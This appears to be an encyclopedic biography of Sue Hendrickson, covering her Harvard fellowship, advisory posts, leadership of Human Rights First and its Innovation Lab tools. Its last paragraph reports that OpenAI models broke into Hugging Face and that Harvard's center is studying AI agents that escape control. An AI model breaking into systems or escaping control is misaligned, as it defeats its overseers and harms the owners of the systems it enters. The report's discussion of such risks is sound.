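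On September 23, 2026, two days after the panel published its findings, OpenAI head Sam Altman and Anthropic head Dario Amodei spoke to the UN Security Council. Altman said, "We could lose control of the future to AI," and Amodei called AI a possible "risk to humanity as a whole" if people managed it poorly. Both asked governments to set safeguards, according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). Chowdhury and Hendrickson had argued that AI's builders should not decide alone how to govern it, and now two of the most powerful builders agreed. But governments also need the builders' knowledge, because a philosopher or a labor lawyer can help decide how much risk is acceptable but cannot judge whether a test environment is secure.

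The same meeting showed how hard it would be to create the body the essay wanted. Britain called for a single set of global standards, and France, which had convened the meeting, called for international regulation. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said the worries were no reason to constrain AI with a "new global governance structure". OpenAI and Anthropic are American companies, so a global body that Washington rejects could advise them but probably not compel them. China's ambassador warned against blocs that force countries to take sides. Hendrix (2026) reported in *At the UN and in Washington, Leaders Clash on Approach to AI* that the United States and China did agree that week to keep talking about AI and to open a channel for serious security incidents. The agreement is much narrower than the essay's proposal and has no place for researchers or civil society.

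Jenny Domino and Jen Weedon also raised the essay's concern about present harms that week, in an article included in Hendrix's roundup. Amid the talk of runaway systems, they asked what AI was doing to "people, communities, and their rights, right now".

### Data beyond privacy and borders

Hendrickson also says on *Sue Hendrickson*, her profile page as a senior fellow at Datasphere, that AI calls for new ways of governing data "that go beyond privacy, personal data, and geographic borders" and deal with the "broader relational and global implications" of decisions based on data. The page is undated, but it describes her as a former executive director, so it is later than the essay.

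She does not explain "relational". Writers on data governance usually mean by it that data about some people affects others. Suppose a car insurer learns from drivers who agreed to share their data that people who drive at night have more accidents, and then raises the price for a night nurse who never shared anything. The insurer has not invaded the nurse's privacy, and a rule requiring consent would not have protected her, because the drivers who supplied the data consented.

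Such cases are harder when they cross borders. If the drivers live in Ohio and the nurse lives in Ontario, US law covers the data collection and Canadian law covers the price, and neither regulator is responsible for the whole process. Hendrickson does not say in her statement who should be responsible for all of it.

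## Fellowship and human rights leadership since June 2023

Hendrickson stepped down as executive director in June 2023, after about sixteen months, and became the Berkman Klein Center's first Global Technology Governance Fellow. The center's board made Elisabeth Sylvan interim executive director while it searched for a successor. The center presented the change as a new role for Hendrickson and gave no reason. She called the governance of technologies such as AI "a multi-year challenge" and said she would organize "initial efforts" during the fellowship.

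Hendrickson published two pieces that month, the essay with Rumman Chowdhury and an article on the center's website, *Exploring the Impacts of Generative AI on the Future of Teaching and Learning*. Sylvan's *Curriculum Vitae* lists her among the article's five authors in alphabetical order, so the order does not show who did most of the work. The article covers the same subject as Hendrickson's work with OpenAI and Khan Academy, but Sylvan does not say whether it came out of that work.

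### The two planned projects

Hendrickson and Chowdhury planned to explore "accountable technical oversight" of AI. Neither Hendrickson nor the center defined the phrase. Technical oversight usually means that people outside a company test its system, for example to see whether a hiring program rejects qualified older applicants. Accountability also requires rules on who picks the testers, who sees the results and what the company must do about bad ones. Without such rules, the company could hire the testers, keep their findings secret and continue to reject those applicants.

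The Berkman Klein Center's *Rumman Chowdhury* page lists a WIRED article from May 8, 2023, in which Chowdhury called for global oversight of AI. The joint essay appeared more than six weeks later, on June 23, so Hendrickson may have joined an argument that Chowdhury had begun.

The project with Jacinda Ardern was to cover ways of fighting online extremism and dealing with harms from language models. By that November, Ardern was working on AI through the Christchurch Call. Axios' *New Zealand's Ardern drafts AI in the fight against extremist content* (2023) explains one of the main worries, that AI can help terrorist material evade detection. Platforms catch much of this material by sharing "hashes", short digital fingerprints of pictures and videos that someone has already identified, and checking the fingerprint of each uploaded file against the shared list. This works for copies, but a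 new AI-generated picture has no fingerprint on the list, and someone can use AI to alter a known picture until it no longer matches. The group Tech Against Terrorism estimated that people were making about 5,000 pieces of terrorist content with AI every week.

Searches for the two projects turn up no paper, tool or policy proposal from either. The essay in The Hill came out just as the fellowship was beginning and contains no method for testing AI systems. Hendrickson may have held meetings or given private advice that left no public record. She also had little time, since she took over Human Rights First less than a year after the fellowship began. Ardern told GZERO Media (2025) that the Christchurch Call later developed open-source tools for smaller platforms and studied how algorithms lead people toward extremism, but no evidence connects Hendrickson with that work.

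### Teaching and advisory posts

Most public information about her other activities in this period comes from Human Rights First's (2024) press release announcing her as interim president. Employers write such releases to present a new leader favorably, and this one gives few dates or details.

It describes her as having been a lecturer at Harvard Law School "on classes relating to human rights and technology", but doesn't name the classes or indicate whether she taught them alone.

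According to the same release, Hendrickson had recently advised the Christchurch Call on becoming a foundation. RNZ's *Christchurch Call to continue as charity* (2024) reports that the Call was moving out of New Zealand's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet to become a charity. Its member leaders had agreed in November 2023 that New Zealand and France should build a "resilient Secretariat" before the Call's fifth anniversary in May 2024, according to Scoop's *NZ/France PMs Announce Launch Of Christchurch Call Foundation*. The new charity would need its own legal structure, board and money, but Human Rights First does not say which of these Hendrickson worked on.

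According to the release, she also took part in US government consultations on AI and "rights-respecting technology", but it includes no agency, date or result. This may refer at least partly to the 2022 meeting at Harvard, which had the same phrase in its title.

She sat on the steering committee of the Laboratory for Women's Rights Online, which brings together governments, international organizations, nonprofits, platforms and researchers. Human Rights First's release mentions it alongside the child protection lab from her Harvard years. The release uses two names for the child protection lab, so a reader could easily count it as two positions.

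Her last advisory post was on the AI Governance Advisory Board of the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), a nonprofit for people who work on privacy and, increasingly, AI governance. Many companies now have their privacy staff check their AI systems too, so the association's training and guidance can affect what those companies do. An advisory board can only make recommendations, however, and no account of Hendrickson's own has turned up.

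### Leading Human Rights First

Human Rights First (2024) announced on May 2, 2024 that its president, Michael Breen, would leave on June 1 after more than five years to lead a new venture. The organization, founded in 1978, represents asylum seekers, supports activists abroad and campaigns against extremism and authoritarian government. On May 29 its board named Hendrickson, already a board member, interim president and chief executive while it looked for a permanent one.

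In the announcement, board co-chair Lynda Clarizio praised Hendrickson's experience with "complex multi stakeholder initiatives." Clarizio practiced at Arnold & Porter from 1987 to 1999 and was then an executive at AOL until 2009, according to Human Rights First. No source connects this background with the appointment.

By November 2024 the organization had dropped "interim" from Hendrickson's title. No announcement of a permanent appointment has turned up, so the shorter title is weak evidence that her position had changed. On April 1, 2025, Human Rights First (2025) named Uzra Zeya its next president, starting on April 21. Zeya was the State Department's under secretary for civilian security, democracy and human rights from 2021 to 2025. Hendrickson had led the organization for almost eleven months.

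Human Rights First won asylum for 382 people and their families in 2024, according to its *Snapshot 2024* (2025). With the law firm Foley Hoag, it also successfully sued the neo-Nazi group Patriot Front over a racist attack at a 2022 march in Boston. Vladimir Kara-Murza, a Russian opposition figure who was advising the organization when Russia jailed him, was freed in a prisoner exchange after two and a half years. Hendrickson can take some credit for these results, but Breen ran the organization for the first five months of the year, and the campaign for Kara-Murza had started under him.

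The job called for a more combative public voice than she had used at Harvard, where she had wanted to bring opposing interests together. The day after the 2024 presidential election, Hendrickson (2024) warned that Donald Trump's return could be among the greatest threats to democracy and human rights that the United States had ever faced. She said Trump had been clear that he meant to disregard people's rights, added, "Believe him," and promised to resist.

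### The Innovation Lab

Human Rights First founded its Innovation Lab in 2019 to build software for people who document abuses or defend others against them. The staff take a problem that activists or lawyers bring them, build a tool with engineers and designers, and test it with the people who would use it. If the test succeeds, Human Rights First may keep the tool, give it to another organization or turn it into a separate nonprofit or company, according to its *2025 Snapshot* (2025).

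One early tool, SurvAI, detects and sorts violent scenes in video. Investigators used a test version on footage of the January 6, 2021 attack on the US Capitol, according to Human Rights First's *Innovation Lab*. An investigator with 1,000 hours of footage might need to watch only the 20 hours the software marks, but would miss any violence in the other 980. Another tool, Raditube, helps journalists and researchers track how extremist ideas spread on YouTube.

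The lab's biggest commercial success is Pyrra, which collects posts from obscure social networks and warns companies and governments about threats against them. It became a separate company in 2021 or 2022 (Human Rights First has given both years), and AlertMedia bought it in 2025. In *President & CEO Remarks*, Zeya (2025) thanked Pyrra for supporting that year's awards dinner.

Pyrra's work is in tension with the essay in The Hill, which objected to software that watches people. Pyrra looks for violent threats by collecting what many people write, including people who threaten no one, and its customers include governments. Its defenders can point out that looking for violent threats differs from timing a warehouse worker's bathroom breaks. Nine days before the essay appeared, Chowdhury told The Guardian, "I do not think ethical surveillance can exist." Hendrickson has not said publicly which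 kinds of monitoring she would accept.

Human Rights First calls Hendrickson "instrumental in the development" of the lab but doesn't say what she did. It names Welton Chang, its first chief technology officer and later head of Pyrra, as the founder of the lab and lists its launch among Breen's achievements. Hendrickson was probably a board member who helped the lab grow.

In 2024, the year she took over, the lab built prototypes of ¡testimo!, a tool that collects survivors' testimony securely, and the AI Asylum Assistant, which is meant to simplify the legal process for asylum seekers. The assistant could help many people who can't find a lawyer, but officials compare an applicant's written account with their interview, so a date that the software gets wrong can make an honest applicant look like a liar. Human Rights First gave no error rates for the prototype in its summary of the year.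 The lab also held its first hackathon, at Howard University, where more than 120 students worked on ideas for protecting democracy and countering disinformation.

The lab's 2025 tools included ReadyNow! and Democracy Watch. More than 14,000 people used ReadyNow!, an app that helps immigrants prepare for possible detention and alert others. Democracy Watch, which uses AI and human reviewers, tracked over 3,800 state and federal bills that Human Rights First considers anti-democratic or a threat to rights. The organization doesn't say when work on either tool began, so it's unclear how much Hendrickson contributed to them.

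### The October 2024 speech

At the organization's awards dinner in New York on October 8, 2024, Hendrickson explained why she supported this work. Most of the speech, which Human Rights First (2024) published a week later, was about refugees, the wars in Gaza, Lebanon and Ukraine, and threats to democracy. In one short paragraph on AI near the end, she said the organization was working "to bring the power of AI to the human rights movement" and called this "a necessity, not an option", because technology gathers people's data, tracks their bodies and movements, and spreads misinformation.

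In their 2023 essay, she and Chowdhury wanted a global body to oversee AI companies, while in the speech she wanted activists to have better tools of their own. The two proposals are compatible, since a group that documents abuses can't wait for a treaty before getting the software it needs. But better tools don't limit the companies or governments doing the tracking, and she did not mention regulating AI in the speech.

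She also called the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and the law built on it a "nonpartisan" basis for judging what governments do. She was talking about war and asylum, but the same basis would have given the global body in her essay a clearer standard than "human flourishing". A regulator can more easily assess whether automated firing denies a worker a fair hearing than whether it helps people flourish.

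### Her present roles and her successors at Harvard

Several websites still list positions that Hendrickson has left. Human Rights First still calls her president in an undated biography, although Zeya has held that post since April 2025. Datasphere lists her as a Harvard fellow and law lecturer, but Human Rights First described both roles in the past tense in May 2024. The dates below show when a source last confirmed each role, and she may have left some since.

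| Role | Last dated confirmation |
|---|---|
| Board member, KID Museum | 2026 |
| Board member, Human Rights First | April 2025 |
| Executive committee, Children Online Protection Lab | May 2024 |
| Steering committee, Laboratory for Women's Rights Online | May 2024 |
| AI Governance Advisory Board, IAPP | May 2024 |
| Senior fellow, Datasphere Initiative | May 2024 |

No new full-time job has come to light since she handed over to Zeya.

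Sylvan was the Berkman Klein Center's interim executive director only from July to October 2023 and left the staff in June 2024. It is unclear who, if anyone, held the post for the next 21 months. Jonathan Zittrain, as faculty director, wrote the opening letter of the center's report in January 2025.

Alex Pascal became executive director of the Berkman Klein Center in late July 2025. According to the center, he had worked on AI and social media policy in the Biden White House from 2021 to 2023 and then studied AI policy at the Harvard Kennedy School. Katy Doyle joined him as managing director in June 2026, as the center prepared for its 30th anniversary, according to its *Meet BKC's New Managing Director* (2026).

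Pascal still held the post in August 2026, when Farrar (2026) interviewed him for Harvard Magazine in *Harvard Expert*. Like Hendrickson and Chowdhury, he thinks that AI's effects on jobs, health care and other parts of daily life deserve more attention, and that officials don't need deep technical knowledge to regulate AI. He differs from them on catastrophic risk, which he said "warrants serious attention". He said that after OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, the center was working on how society could deal with powerful AI agents that escape control.
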